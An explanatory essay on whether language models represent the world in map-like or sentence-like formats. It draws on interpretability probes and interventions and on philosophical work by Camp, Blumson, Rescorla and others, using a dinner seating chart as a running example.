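# Do language models represent the world in maps or in sentences?

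## What does it mean to ask whether a language model uses maps or sentences inside?

A traveller can record that Lyon is south of Paris by writing the sentence "Lyon is south of Paris", or by drawing a map with a dot for each city and reading the relation off the dots. When she adds a dot for Dijon to the map, she fixes Dijon's direction from every other city on it, so a map of a hundred cities needs only two hundred coordinates to settle the directions between all 4,950 pairs. If she uses sentences, she has to write down each relation separately or have a rule for inferring it from others, such as one that gets her from "Lyon is south of Dijon" and "Dijon is south of Paris" to "Lyon is south of Paris". But sentences can also express things that seem hard to draw on a map, such as "either Lyon is south of Paris or this atlas is wrong".

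Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text. Researchers can use the numbers inside them to work out roughly where a named city lies or when a historical figure lived. They can also work out which pieces stand where in a board game from the numbers inside networks trained only on lists of moves. So these networks contain some facts about the world, or about a small artificial world such as a board. Whether they represent those facts in maps or in sentences is a separate question, and it connects these engineering experiments to a much older dispute among philosophers about what human thought is made of.

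### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, most of the probability should fall on "be". During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these predictions with the real continuation and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to reduce the error. This training objective does not fully describe what the finished network does, so we have to examine the network to find out. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that a network trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens and has nothing else going on inside.

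The transformer, the dominant design for language models, has a stack of layers. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers, and each layer revises the list based on the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. This space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but it computes new activation vectors for every text.

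Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now standard picture of how the layers cooperate. Every layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result back in. After *L* layers the vector for a token is therefore just a sum,

x_L = x_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L,

where x_0 is the starting vector and each Δ is what one layer contributed. Whatever a layer adds stays available until some later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect the three-hundredth number in the list to mean anything by itself, and researchers mostly look for meaningful directions in the space instead.

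Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance and adds a mixture of their information, weighted by those scores, to the token's own vector. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about the class to the vector for "it".

### Probes and interventions

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They run the model on many sentences, save the activation vectors from some layer, and fit a small model of their own, a probe, to predict singular or plural from the vectors. Then they test the probe on fresh sentences. A linear probe may use only a weighted sum of the entries,

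w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n + b,

and for singular versus plural the experimenter checks which side of a threshold the sum falls on. For a quantity such as latitude the sum is itself the estimate. The restriction to something this simple is deliberate. An elaborate enough probe could do the work that the experimenter hopes to find in the network, and its success would then be evidence mainly about the probe.

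Even when a simple probe succeeds, the model may not represent what the probe decodes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, ask the reader to imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might decode the word from the ripples. But we wouldn't conclude that the pond represents the word, because nothing in the pond uses that information.

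To close the gap, experimenters intervene: they change an activation vector in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lasri and colleagues (2022), whose work Millière and Buckner cite in their later survey, erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects suffered directly. An older case is even plainer. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. When they held that neuron at zero during generation, the network wrote negative text; at one, it wrote positive text. (Donnelly and Roegiest later questioned how large a part the neuron plays in the network's predictions, though without a clear result.)

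### Content, vehicle and format

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what it represents, in the traveller's case that Lyon is south of Paris. The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, such as the ink on the page or, in a network, all or part of an activation vector. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines vehicles as potential carriers of content, so a researcher can identify one before knowing what, if anything, it represents. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) starts from an analysis that also includes format, which concerns how vehicles are structured and what a system can do with them because of that structure. The traveller's plan and her list share a content and are both made of ink, but they differ in format.

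Networks don't necessarily use maps just because their activation vectors are points in a space. A scanned map and a typed letter are both strings of numbers on a hard disk, and one is a map and the other a letter because of how programs and people use those numbers. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that identifying a format takes more than knowing what information a mark carries or which physical mark carries it. We also have to find out how users access and manipulate the representation, which other representations the same system can produce, and how changing one aspect of the representation changes what the whole represents. Inside a network the "users" are the later layers, so a claim about format is partly a claim about those layers.

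### What "world model" means here

Much of the experimental work goes under the heading of world models, and the phrase has several meanings. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, generally mean an internal state from which one can recover the situation behind the input, and which the network uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this into a definition. Take a board game. Let *w* be a game in progress, α the process that turns it into a written list of moves, f₁ the part of the network that turns the list into activation vectors, and g a probe from some agreed class of simple functions. Let φ be an ordinary description of the position, of the kind a spectator could give. The network contains a world model if

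φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

at least to a good approximation. In words, reading the position off the network gives the same result as looking at the board.

As it stands, the definition admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The position doesn't count if an equally simple function could read it straight from the list of moves, because the network would then have learned nothing by representing it. It also doesn't count if it is already in the output, because the task then more or less forced the network to represent it. Finally, the state must have a causal effect on what the network produces, which researchers can test by intervening on the state. Li and colleagues don't consider good performance enough, since a program could get every board state in tic-tac-toe right by looking up move sequences in a table, and it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game.

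In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward, a world model takes the current state and a proposed action and predicts what happens next. In David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), a large network first learns to model the environment, and a small controller then uses that model to learn its task. The designers decided in advance that the system would have a world model and where it would be. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so a network could have a world model in their sense, a record of the current state, without being able to predict what happens next.

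The word "map" is confusing here because it also names one level in a scale of models proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. Melanie Mitchell illustrates the scale with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. At the bottom is a table of memorised answers. Next is a map of the planets, which shows which one is nearest the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can be used to work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. Li and colleagues describe their own notion as "map-type" in Andreas's sense, which distinguishes maps from orreries and simulators, not from sentences. A list of sixty-four statements, one for each square, could therefore satisfy their definition just as well as anything map-like.

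Millière and Buckner define a world model more narrowly. Even their minimal definition requires it to be structure-preserving, meaning that relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented. This already favours maps, so the less demanding definition seems preferable while the format is still in dispute.

### Two pictures of thought

The language of thought hypothesis holds that thinking operates on internal representations structured like sentences. On this view, someone who believes that Paris is north of London stands in the right relation to a mental sentence whose parts denote Paris, London and the relation of being north of. Jerry Fodor revived this old idea in 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the main motivation for it is that it would explain why thought seems productive and systematic. Thought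 seems productive because anyone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on, with no obvious limit except memory and patience. It seems systematic because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A finite stock of mental words, with rules for combining them that can be applied again to their own results, would account for both. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this argument against neural networks. They argued that a network either fails to be productive and systematic or succeeds by implementing a symbol system, in which case the network is only the hardware.

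The rival picture goes back to Frank Ramsey, who described belief as a map by which we steer. David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, took this seriously as an account of belief, and Camp complains in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that philosophers theorising about the mind look almost exclusively to language. Defenders of the map picture have a good reply to Fodor's argument, because maps are productive and systematic too. Anyone who can understand a map on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne) can understand one on which Fitzroy is east of Collingwood. Logic is harder for the map picture to explain, because the negation of a map does not seem to be a map, and people plainly have beliefs with "not", "or" and "if" in them. Blumson argues in *Mental Maps* that maps and sentences share the same kind of compositional and recursive structure,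 and so doubts that the two pictures compete at all. If Blumson is right, we would learn very little about which format a network uses from finding that it can recombine familiar parts in new ways.

### Information, use and format

Someone who reports that a language model "has a map of the world" may be answering any of three questions: whether the network holds information about where places are, whether it uses that information to produce its output, and what format the information is in. Probes give evidence about whether the information is there, and interventions give evidence about whether the network uses it, but good results on both do not establish the format. For example, a text file with a thousand sentences, each giving the latitude of one city, would pass both tests even though it stores its information in sentences. A very simple program could recover every latitude from the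 file, and editing the sentence about Lyon would change the answer about Lyon from any program that consults it.

It would also be strange to insist that the neuron that tracks favourable reviews must be either a map or a sentence. It carries information and affects the output, but it has only a single value, with no parts whose arrangement could matter and no subject or predicate.

Four bodies of evidence bear on this question for language models and their close relatives. Networks trained on transcripts of board games, above all Othello, have internal states from which a linear probe can read the state of the board. The coordinates of places and the dates of events can be estimated from language models' activation vectors. The vectors for colour words may be arranged in something like the way people perceive colours to be related. At first glance, these three findings look like evidence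 for maps. The fourth body of evidence, on entity binding, concerns how a model records that one person in a story has the pie and another has the jam. It looks more like evidence for sentences, because a large part of the purpose of sentence structure is to keep track of what goes with what.

A language model might use maps, sentences or both. Using different formats for different subjects, such as geography and stories, is only one way it could use both. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a single language model contains several kinds of representational vehicle and several formats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pluralism about human minds as widespread in cognitive science. Paper titles are a poor guide to which answer an experiment supports. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models store relations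 given in a prompt mainly as pairwise links rather than in a global coordinate system, so these "maps" are closer to a list of connections than to a single map of the whole layout.

The answer might also be neither. A network could rely on a large patchwork of narrow rules, or the tidy geometry that researchers find could be a by-product of which words appear near each other in text. Maps and sentences are also things people make for other people to look at, and Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think an account of internal formats shouldn't rely on intuitions drawn from them. A network's format need not be one that anyone has ever put on paper, and it could easily combine some of the useful properties of maps with some of those of sentences.

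## What separates a map from a set of sentences?

A host is seating four dinner guests at a long table with six chairs, numbered clockwise. Chair 1 is at the head, chairs 2 and 3 are along one side, chair 4 is at the foot, and chairs 5 and 6 are along the other side. Ann gets chair 1, Bo chair 2, Cy chair 4 and Dee chair 5. The host can record the plan by drawing the table from above and writing each name at its place, or by writing four sentences such as "Ann sits in chair 1" and "Bo sits in chair 2".

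The seating chart is a very simple map, and it contains written names, so the difference between maps and sentences can't be that maps use pictures and sentences use words. Camp points out that a mark on a map can have an entirely arbitrary connection to what it stands for.

### How sentences combine their parts

Camp looks for the difference in how the parts combine. She surveys five operations that have been proposed as what holds a proposition together. One is predication, which applies a predicate to what a name denotes and yields something true or false. Another is Merge, which in Noam Chomsky's linguistics joins two items into a set. She finds that all five share four features.

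These operations are digital, by which she means they take a small number of separate items, usually one or two. They are universal, or nearly so, in that the same operation joins "Ann" to "sits in chair 1", "Ann" to "is allergic to nuts", and "seven" to "is prime". They are asymmetrical because the items play different roles or the order of combination matters, so "Ann owes Bo money" and "Bo owes Ann money" differ in meaning. They are also recursive because their results can be used as inputs, as in "Dee doubts that Cy thinks that Ann owes Bo money". An operation that is both asymmetrical and recursive produces a hierarchy of phrases nested inside phrases.

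On the seating chart, writing a name at a chair always means that this guest sits there. This would still be true if the host replaced the names with any other symbols. No arrangement of "Ann" and "Bo" around the table can mean that Ann owes Bo money. Camp thinks it simpler to suppose that maps combine their parts by an operation other than predication, one that uses spatial relations to represent spatial relations. She finds it ad hoc to say that charts use predication just as sentences do, but that the people who draw them happen to predicate only location. Family trees support her case by showing that a format can have a good deal of sentence-like structure without being a language. They branch, and they are digital, asymmetrical and recursive, but a shared node can only mean shared ancestry.

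The host also can't record on the chart that someone at the table is a vegetarian without putting the vegetarian in some chair. Marks at the same place generally add up without modifying one another. One exception is a map Camp imagines, on which hue shows the most common disease in a region, saturation shows how frequent it is, and texture shows how reliable the figures are. The information on this map is layered, since the reliability is that of a claim about frequency. But she attributes the layering to what the marks mean (reliability has to be the reliability of something), not to any nesting of the marks themselves. She concludes that maps are largely flat, and that they are holistic because each mark helps to represent many relations at once.

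### Maps as conjunctions

The opposing view treats a map as a collection of simple sentences in an unusual script. Casati and Varzi (1999), in *Parts and Places*, hold that maps can have a formal, compositional semantics, meaning a set of rules that derive what a whole map represents from what its parts represent. Blumson's *Depiction and Composition* (2014) explains how this works. Regions of the map are like names, because they stand for regions of the world, and colours are like predicates, because they stand for properties. Suppose Bo and Dee are vegetarians and the host shades their chairs green. All the green on the chart, taken together, is what the theory calls an atomic map stage, and it is true if and only if

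(a) the chairs shaded green hold vegetarians, and
(b) the other chairs do not.

The whole chart is true if and only if all its atomic stages are true, so it works like a string of sentences joined by "and".

Pratt's semantics of 1993, which Camp also discusses, is closer still to a list. Each symbol on the map is a pair, with a component X that stands for something and a component (x, y) that gives its position. One function, I, takes the first component to a thing in the world, and another, μ, takes the second to a place:

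⟨X, (x, y)⟩ is true if and only if I(X) is located at μ(x, y).

The host's chart then amounts to four such pairs. The whole chart is true if each pair is true and the area contains nothing else of the kinds the chart marks.

Camp grants that both theories arguably get the truth-conditions largely right, but she objects that they misdescribe how maps work. If positions on a map were names of places, a map of no particular place should be incomplete, like a sentence without a subject. But a caterer can draw a seating chart before anyone has booked a room and give it to the staff as an instruction. Camp's own example is a drugstore chain whose branches all follow one floor plan. Her main objection concerns what happens when a map changes.

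### Moving one guest

Bo moves from chair 2 to chair 3. On the chart, the host moves one name.

The number of sentences the host has to change depends on which ones the host has written. Four guests make six pairs, so recording how the guests sit relative to one another takes six more sentences, such as "Cy sits two places clockwise from Bo". Bo's move makes the three that mention Bo false, along with the sentence that gives Bo's chair, so four of the ten sentences have to change. At a table of forty guests, it would be 40 of 820. A careless host might correct only some of them, and the list would then contradict itself. Camp points out that nobody can make this mistake on a map, because moving Bo's name on a chart also changes its position relative to the other names.

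The host could drop the six extra sentences, keep only the four that give chairs, and work out the rest by counting. Moving Bo would then change a single sentence, so in this respect the list would do as well as the chart. This short list is in effect Pratt's theory of the chart. Camp replies that a reader of the list has to infer the relations among guests, using background facts about how the places are arranged, whereas on a map they come as a "free ride". She admits that talk of what is easy or direct sounds suspiciously psychological, so she puts more weight on updating.

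Numbering the chairs hides some of the difference. If the chairs had names instead, and the list read "Bo sits in Ash" and "Cy sits in Elm", it would be just as accurate, but readers couldn't tell who sits next to whom without also being told which chairs are adjacent. Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, similarly objects that Pratt simply stipulates which coordinates go with which places, so the arrangement of the coordinates contributes nothing to what the map represents. Casati and Varzi do better, because their rules require connected regions on the map to stand for connected regions of the world. Camp replies to them that if a map's parts were merely conjoined, each colour could have its own sheet of paper, and a printer could replace one sheet without regard to the others.

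Some facts are easier to keep up to date in sentences than on the chart. If the host has shaded the vegetarians' chairs green, moving Bo takes three changes: moving the name, removing the green from chair 2, and adding it to chair 3. The sentence "Bo is a vegetarian" needs no change. Updating on a map is automatic only for the relations that its layout represents, and no map represents all of them. Greenberg gives the example of a hiker choosing between two landmarks. The one that looks nearer on the map may be farther away on the ground because a steep slope lies in between. The map is still accurate, since it represents only horizontal positions.

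Camp allows in a footnote that a computer or a brain could contain maps. To count as a map, a structure must have the function of representing a domain that is spatial in a broad sense, and its elements must be related so that operating on them automatically produces matching changes in what the structure represents. The second condition is the part of her account that interventions on a network can test most directly.

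### The empty chair

Suppose Bo cancels. If the host erases Bo's name from the seating chart, the chart shows an empty chair. If the host instead has a list of sentences and crosses out "Bo sits in chair 3", the remaining sentences don't specify whether anyone sits there.

Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, calls the idea behind this the Absence Intuition. If a marker for some property appears on a map, then its absence from a position signifies that the corresponding place lacks that property. Predication doesn't work this way, because "Dee is a vegetarian" does not generally signify that nobody else is. Rescorla concludes that putting a marker on a map combines meanings differently from attaching a predicate to a name. The mismatch appears in condition (b) of Casati and Varzi's theory, which makes the truth of the green shading depend on chairs that aren't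 green. Aguilera, in *Heterogeneous inference with maps*, reports a related test of Rescorla's. Deleting "Jack" from "Jack is hungry" leaves something neither true nor false, but deleting a marker from a map leaves a map that can still be accurate or inaccurate.

Blumson would drop condition (b) and explain the intuition by what we expect of cooperative people. If two friends are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says that Portugal is too mountainous, the other will gather that Spain is not, although the remark doesn't mention Spain. Similarly, we assume that a mapmaker who marked some mountains would have marked the others. Rescorla had anticipated this reply and objected to it. Suppose a map of a mountain range has a blank area, and someone cuts that area out of a second copy. Without condition (b), the two maps have the same truth-conditions, but only the first suggests that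 the area has no mountains. Blumson answers that the first map still represents the area, so we expect its maker to have marked any mountains there, while the second doesn't represent the area at all.

Blumson seems to have the better of this exchange, partly because the intuition depends on the map's purpose. Camp observes that when someone sketches the way to a party and marks a petrol station just before an important turn, nobody concludes that there are no other petrol stations on the route. And a missing name matters a great deal on a club's guest list, which is only a list of names. Many maps do seem distinctive in that their marks come in families of mutually exclusive alternatives, an idea Camp takes from John Kulvicki. Each chair on the chart has five possible states, one for each guest and one for nobody, so a host who leaves a chair blank has marked it as empty. With a list of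 sentences, the host would have to add a rule that no two guests share a chair, and another that the list is complete.

### What the two formats have in common

The six chairs and four guests allow 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 seatings. A reader can understand all 360 charts by learning ten rules, four for the names and six for the chairs. Blumson uses a test from Gareth Evans to decide whether someone relies on such rules. A speaker of a language with ten names and ten predicates might know twenty rules or might have memorised a hundred sentences, and we can find out which by seeing what the speaker learns and forgets together. Someone who reads the chart using the rules and then forgets who "Bo" refers to should have trouble with Bo in every seating.

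Blumson uses contour lines to show how maps can involve recursion. One rule gives the height of a small circle at the summit, and a second rule makes each neighbouring line a fixed interval higher or lower. Because the second rule can be applied to its own results, it covers any number of lines. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had objected that such rules would have nothing to start from, because a map can be cut into a jigsaw in any number of ways and so has no smallest meaningful pieces. Blumson replies that the rules can start from medium-sized pieces, such as a whole contour line. He also concedes that some new meanings don't require recursion, because on a map with a scale, every slight change in the distance between two marks produces a new map with a new meaning.

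Camp agrees that maps are compositional and systematic, so the dispute is over whether maps and sentences have the same kind of structure. Blumson thinks they do. He argues that a map's resemblance to its territory explains why people adopted the system of maps but isn't part of the system's syntax or semantics. On his view, people who had never noticed the resemblance could follow the same rules by convention. This argument is persuasive for a finished map but less so for a map that someone is changing, because Bo's relations to the other guests update automatically only if the marks really stand in the corresponding relations. And although the contour rule is recursive, applying it again only gives another height, so it can't express anything like Dee's doubts about what Cy thinks.

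### "Either Ann or Bo sits at the head"

Now suppose the host has lost the chart and remembers only that either Ann or Bo sits at the head. The host can easily write that as a sentence. On a new chart, writing both names at chair 1 would put both guests there, writing only one would claim more than the host remembers, and leaving the chair blank would suggest that nobody sits there. Of the 360 seatings, 120 fit what the host remembers. If every chart has to place every guest, the host needs all 120 charts and a note that one of them is right. If a blank may mean "unknown", two charts are enough, one with Ann at the head and one with Bo, but the host still has to connect them with an "or". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers a mental language with thoughts of this form, "[map 1] or [map 2]", in which the "or" is not part of either map.

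Camp suggests that stripes could mark alternatives, so the host might write "Ann" and "Bo" at chair 1 in striped letters. This works for one disjunction. To add that either Cy or Dee sits at the foot, the host would need a second pattern of stripes to show which alternatives belong together, and would soon need something like brackets to keep them apart. Blumson points to a more general solution in the graphs of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, where drawing two things side by side means "and" and circling something means "not". Since "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)", the host can circle a small chart with Ann at the head, circle another with Bo at the head, and draw a large circle around both. These two devices are enough to build every connective of elementary logic.

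So, as Blumson says, ordinary maps lack "not" and "or" but don't have to. But unlike marks on a map, the circles get their meaning from which one lies inside which, and moving a circled chart an inch to the left changes nothing. The host has therefore added the nested structure that Camp finds in sentences. It seems more accurate to call the result a mixed format than a map that can express disjunction.

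A system can also be undecided between possibilities without any symbol for "or". Rescorla has suggested, in work that Blumson discusses, that robots navigate by attaching probabilities to maps and revising those probabilities as evidence comes in. The host could likewise give some weight to the charts with Ann at the head and the rest to those with Bo. Blumson answers that one could attach probabilities to sentences just as well. That is true, so being undecided between two options is not evidence for either format.

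### Six properties of a language of thought

In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) argue that much of cognition uses a language of thought, which they identify by six properties: discrete constituents, role-filler independence, predicate-argument structure, logical operators, inferential promiscuity and abstract content. They treat each property as a matter of degree and somewhat independent of the others. Perhaps none is strictly necessary, but they expect the six to occur together, so evidence for one makes the others more likely.

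Maps can have at least three of these properties. The seating chart has discrete constituents, because the host can rub out "Bo" and leave everything else as it was. In a picture of a pink square, by contrast, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape. Maps can also have abstract content, because a symbol can stand for a category without showing details, as a cross can stand for a church of any shape. The third property, inferential promiscuity, means that representations are available for automatic inference without help from a natural language. Many philosophers agree that maps can support inference, and Aguilera argues that maps and sentences can even serve as premises in the same argument. From the original chart and the sentence "whoever sits in chair 2 pours the wine", the host can conclude that Bo pours the wine.

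Logical operators can apply to maps without being part of them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" is valid even if A and B are maps, because it depends only on the operators.

Role-filler independence is a matter of degree. In "John loves Mary", the role of lover stays the same whoever fills it, and "John" stays the same whichever role it fills. In the seating chart, chairs act as roles and guests as fillers, but moving a guest's marker also changes its position relative to everything else on the map. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues therefore deny that maps have full role-filler independence.

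They are stricter about predicate-argument structure. The representation itself must contain a predicate and an argument, so a single unstructured node in a neural network doesn't qualify, even if it expresses the proposition that John smokes. They say that maps often, and perhaps always, lack this structure. Aguilera disagrees, but she uses a weaker notion of predication from Wilfrid Sellars, which needs only something that refers and some way of characterising what it refers to, with no separate predicate symbol. Greenberg takes a position in between. On a map, unlike in a sentence, a single mark both expresses a property and picks out an object. But he thinks the deeper structure of subject and predicate survives, because the kind of mark gives the property by convention and its position in the layout picks out the object. Whether maps predicate therefore depends a good deal on how strictly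 one defines predication. Nested structure and an operation that can combine nearly anything are safer tests for sentences.

### Map-like and analog

Being a map and being analog are separate properties, though people sometimes equate them. In an analog representation, some quantity varies smoothly with the thing it represents. The seating chart is a map, but its six places are discrete. So is everything in a chess diagram, which has six kinds of figurine in two colours on sixty-four squares. A mercury thermometer is analog, because its column rises smoothly with the temperature, but it is not a map, because the column has only one value at a time, like the neuron that tracks favourable reviews. A representation can also be both analog and map-like, as a road map is, or neither, like the numerals on a digital thermometer. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accordingly list maps and analog magnitudes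 as separate formats.

Camp's word "digital" can add to the confusion, because it describes how many items an operation combines at a time. The seating chart has discrete places but is not digital in her sense, since each name is related to all the others at once. So a network's representation can be a map even if its states are discrete, and representing a quantity along a smooth line isn't enough to make it one.

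Most of the differences that remain are matters of degree, and several depend on the conventions of a particular map:

| Feature | Maps | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| What combining two parts means | That something is at a place | Almost anything, depending on the predicate |
| Relations among the items | Hold among the marks themselves | Need a sentence each, or a rule for inferring them |
| Bo changes chairs | One name moves, and three relations change with it | One sentence changes if the relations are inferred, four of ten if they are written out |
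| Updating only some of the relations | Impossible for relations that the layout represents | Possible, and leaves a contradiction |
| Nesting | Little or none | No fixed limit |
| A missing mark or sentence | Often means that the thing is absent | Usually means nothing |
| "Someone here is a vegetarian" | Only by choosing a place for the vegetarian | One sentence |
| "Either Ann or Bo sits at the head" | Needs several maps, or an added device such as stripes or circles | One sentence |
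| Smooth variation | Possible but not required | Not in the symbols themselves |

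## How can the format of a network's activations be tested?

Suppose a network reads the host's instructions, such as "Ann takes chair 1" and "Bo takes chair 2", and ends up with an activation vector from which an experimenter can recover the whole seating. The vector might contain a plan of the table, with two numbers giving each guest's position as seen from above. The head is at (0, 2), chair 2 at (1, 1), chair 3 at (1, −1), the foot at (0, −2), chair 5 at (−1, −1) and chair 6 at (−1, 1). Or the vector might contain a list of twenty-four numbers, one for each sentence of the form "Bo sits in chair 3". Each number is 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

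A linear probe for whether Bo sits in chair 3 succeeds on both the list and the plan. On the list, it reads a single number. On the plan, it computes 2x − y from Bo's coordinates. This value is 3 at chair 3 and at most 2 at every other chair, so a threshold of 2.5 gives the right answer. Similarly, a probe that recovers the colour of every square on a game board would succeed on both a diagram of the board and a list of sixty-four statements.

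Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derived working probes from yet another kind of code, the tensor product representation. It has a vector r for each role (here a chair) and a vector f for each filler (here a guest), and it stores the seating as a sum of products,

h = f_Ann ⊗ r_1 + f_Bo ⊗ r_2 + f_Cy ⊗ r_4 + f_Dee ⊗ r_5,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. To find out who sits in chair 2, one multiplies h by a vector that gives 1 when combined with r_2 and 0 when combined with any other role vector, so that only f_Bo is left. This takes nothing more than weighted sums, so a linear probe can do it. Zhang and McCoy fitted such codes to language models reading sentences like "the actor will see the chef", and the probes they calculated from the codes were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual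 way. But the calculation works whether or not neighbouring chairs have similar role vectors (it only requires that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others). The probe's success therefore doesn't tell us whether the code lays the chairs out as a plan would.

### Different formats, same behaviour

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when they debated whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the debate, because an experiment always tests a format together with the processes that operate on it.

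Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus S, T the process that transforms the resulting representation, and D the process that turns the result into a response. The theory predicts the response D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival format that preserves all the distinctions the first one makes, so that a one-to-one translation f leads from the first format to the second and its inverse f⁻¹ leads back. Give the rival the processes

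E\* = f∘E,  T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹,  D\* = D∘f⁻¹,

where the process on the right acts first. Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))), and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. They can also predict the same reaction times, if we may assume that corresponding steps take equally long.

Anderson's example shows that T\* can change the propositions directly. It doesn't have to translate them into a picture, change the picture, and translate it back, which could look like a cheat. In a well-known experiment, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. According to one theory, they rotate a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. According to the rival theory, they store the letter as propositions about its lines and their angles to an axis, and only have to change the angles in equally small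 steps.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He criticised several of its assumptions, including that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. His criticism is fair for many pairs of theories. For example, "Bo sits next to Ann" doesn't specify which side Bo is on, but a picture usually shows it. However, a full diagram of a game board and a full list of its squares carry the same information, so Anderson's argument holds for them.

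Anderson made an exception for physiological data. He thought the issue would be settled if we could open the brain and watch it operate on pictures or propositions, but nobody could do that in 1978. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation, read every weight, and rerun the same input with one vector changed, so they can study T directly instead of inferring it from responses.

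However, experimenters still have to translate between activations and what they think the activations represent, which raises a similar problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a common kind of intervention. The experimenter replaces the part of an activation vector that supposedly stores some variable with the corresponding part from a run on another input, then checks whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also got a perfect score from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Restricting the translation to linear functions blocks this result, but that restriction is an assumption about how networks encode things.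 Researchers testing for a format should therefore choose a simple translation before looking at the results.

### Formats as computational profiles

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani propose a way of describing a format without first asking whether it resembles a map or a sentence. They start with the vehicles and count only the differences between them that the rest of the system responds to. For example, the voltages in a digital computer vary continuously, but only two ranges of voltage matter. A vehicle's inner constraints are the values it can take and the number of dimensions along which it can vary. The outer constraints are the ways the value of one vehicle limits the values of the others. Together, the inner and outer constraints make up a computational profile, and on their account a format is such a profile.

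They compare this to sorting action figures by which limbs move, which positions each limb can take, and whether moving one leg drags the other along. The seating plan is another example. If the host lays four name cards on a drawing of the table, each card can be in one of six places (an inner constraint) and no two cards can share a place (an outer constraint). This allows 360 states, all of them possible seatings. If the host instead writes down or leaves out each of the twenty-four sentences, there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, states. Nearly all of these are incomplete or contradictory, but nothing in the sentences themselves rules them out. The two formats can record the same seatings, but they have very different profiles.

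Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani apply their account to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. They prefer to call the system these cells belong to a partially connected stochastic array. Many neuroscientists call it a "cognitive map", but Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think the comparison is misleading for three reasons. The cells are not arranged in the brain as the spots are arranged in the world. One cell's activity affects another's only with some probability, and printed maps have nothing like that. The same system also seems to serve non-spatial tasks, including ones that involve "distances" between concepts.

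Their reasons count more against a likeness to paper maps than against a map-like format in general. Cells that represent nearby places tend to activate each other, so a relation among the cells corresponds to a relation among the places. A format can be map-like in this sense without being laid out in space or representing space. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani allow that public formats are useful as rough first hypotheses, provided researchers are ready to revise them.

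### Six tests

The list below turns these ideas into questions about a network. It combines Camp's criteria, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's constraints, and the properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues associate with a language of thought. It is not an established procedure.

| Question | If the format is a map | If the format is sentential |
|---|---|---|
| Can an experimenter edit one element alone? | Yes, one item can move while the rest stay put | Yes, and a single relation can change too |
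| Do dependent relations change with it? | Yes, in the same step | Only if something rewrites or infers them |
| Do nearby things have similar codes? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Does later computation depend on that nearness? | Yes | No |
| Can any filler take any role? | Any item can go in any place, but being at a place is the only role | Yes, and there are many kinds of role |
| Can structures contain other structures? | Hardly | Yes, to some depth |

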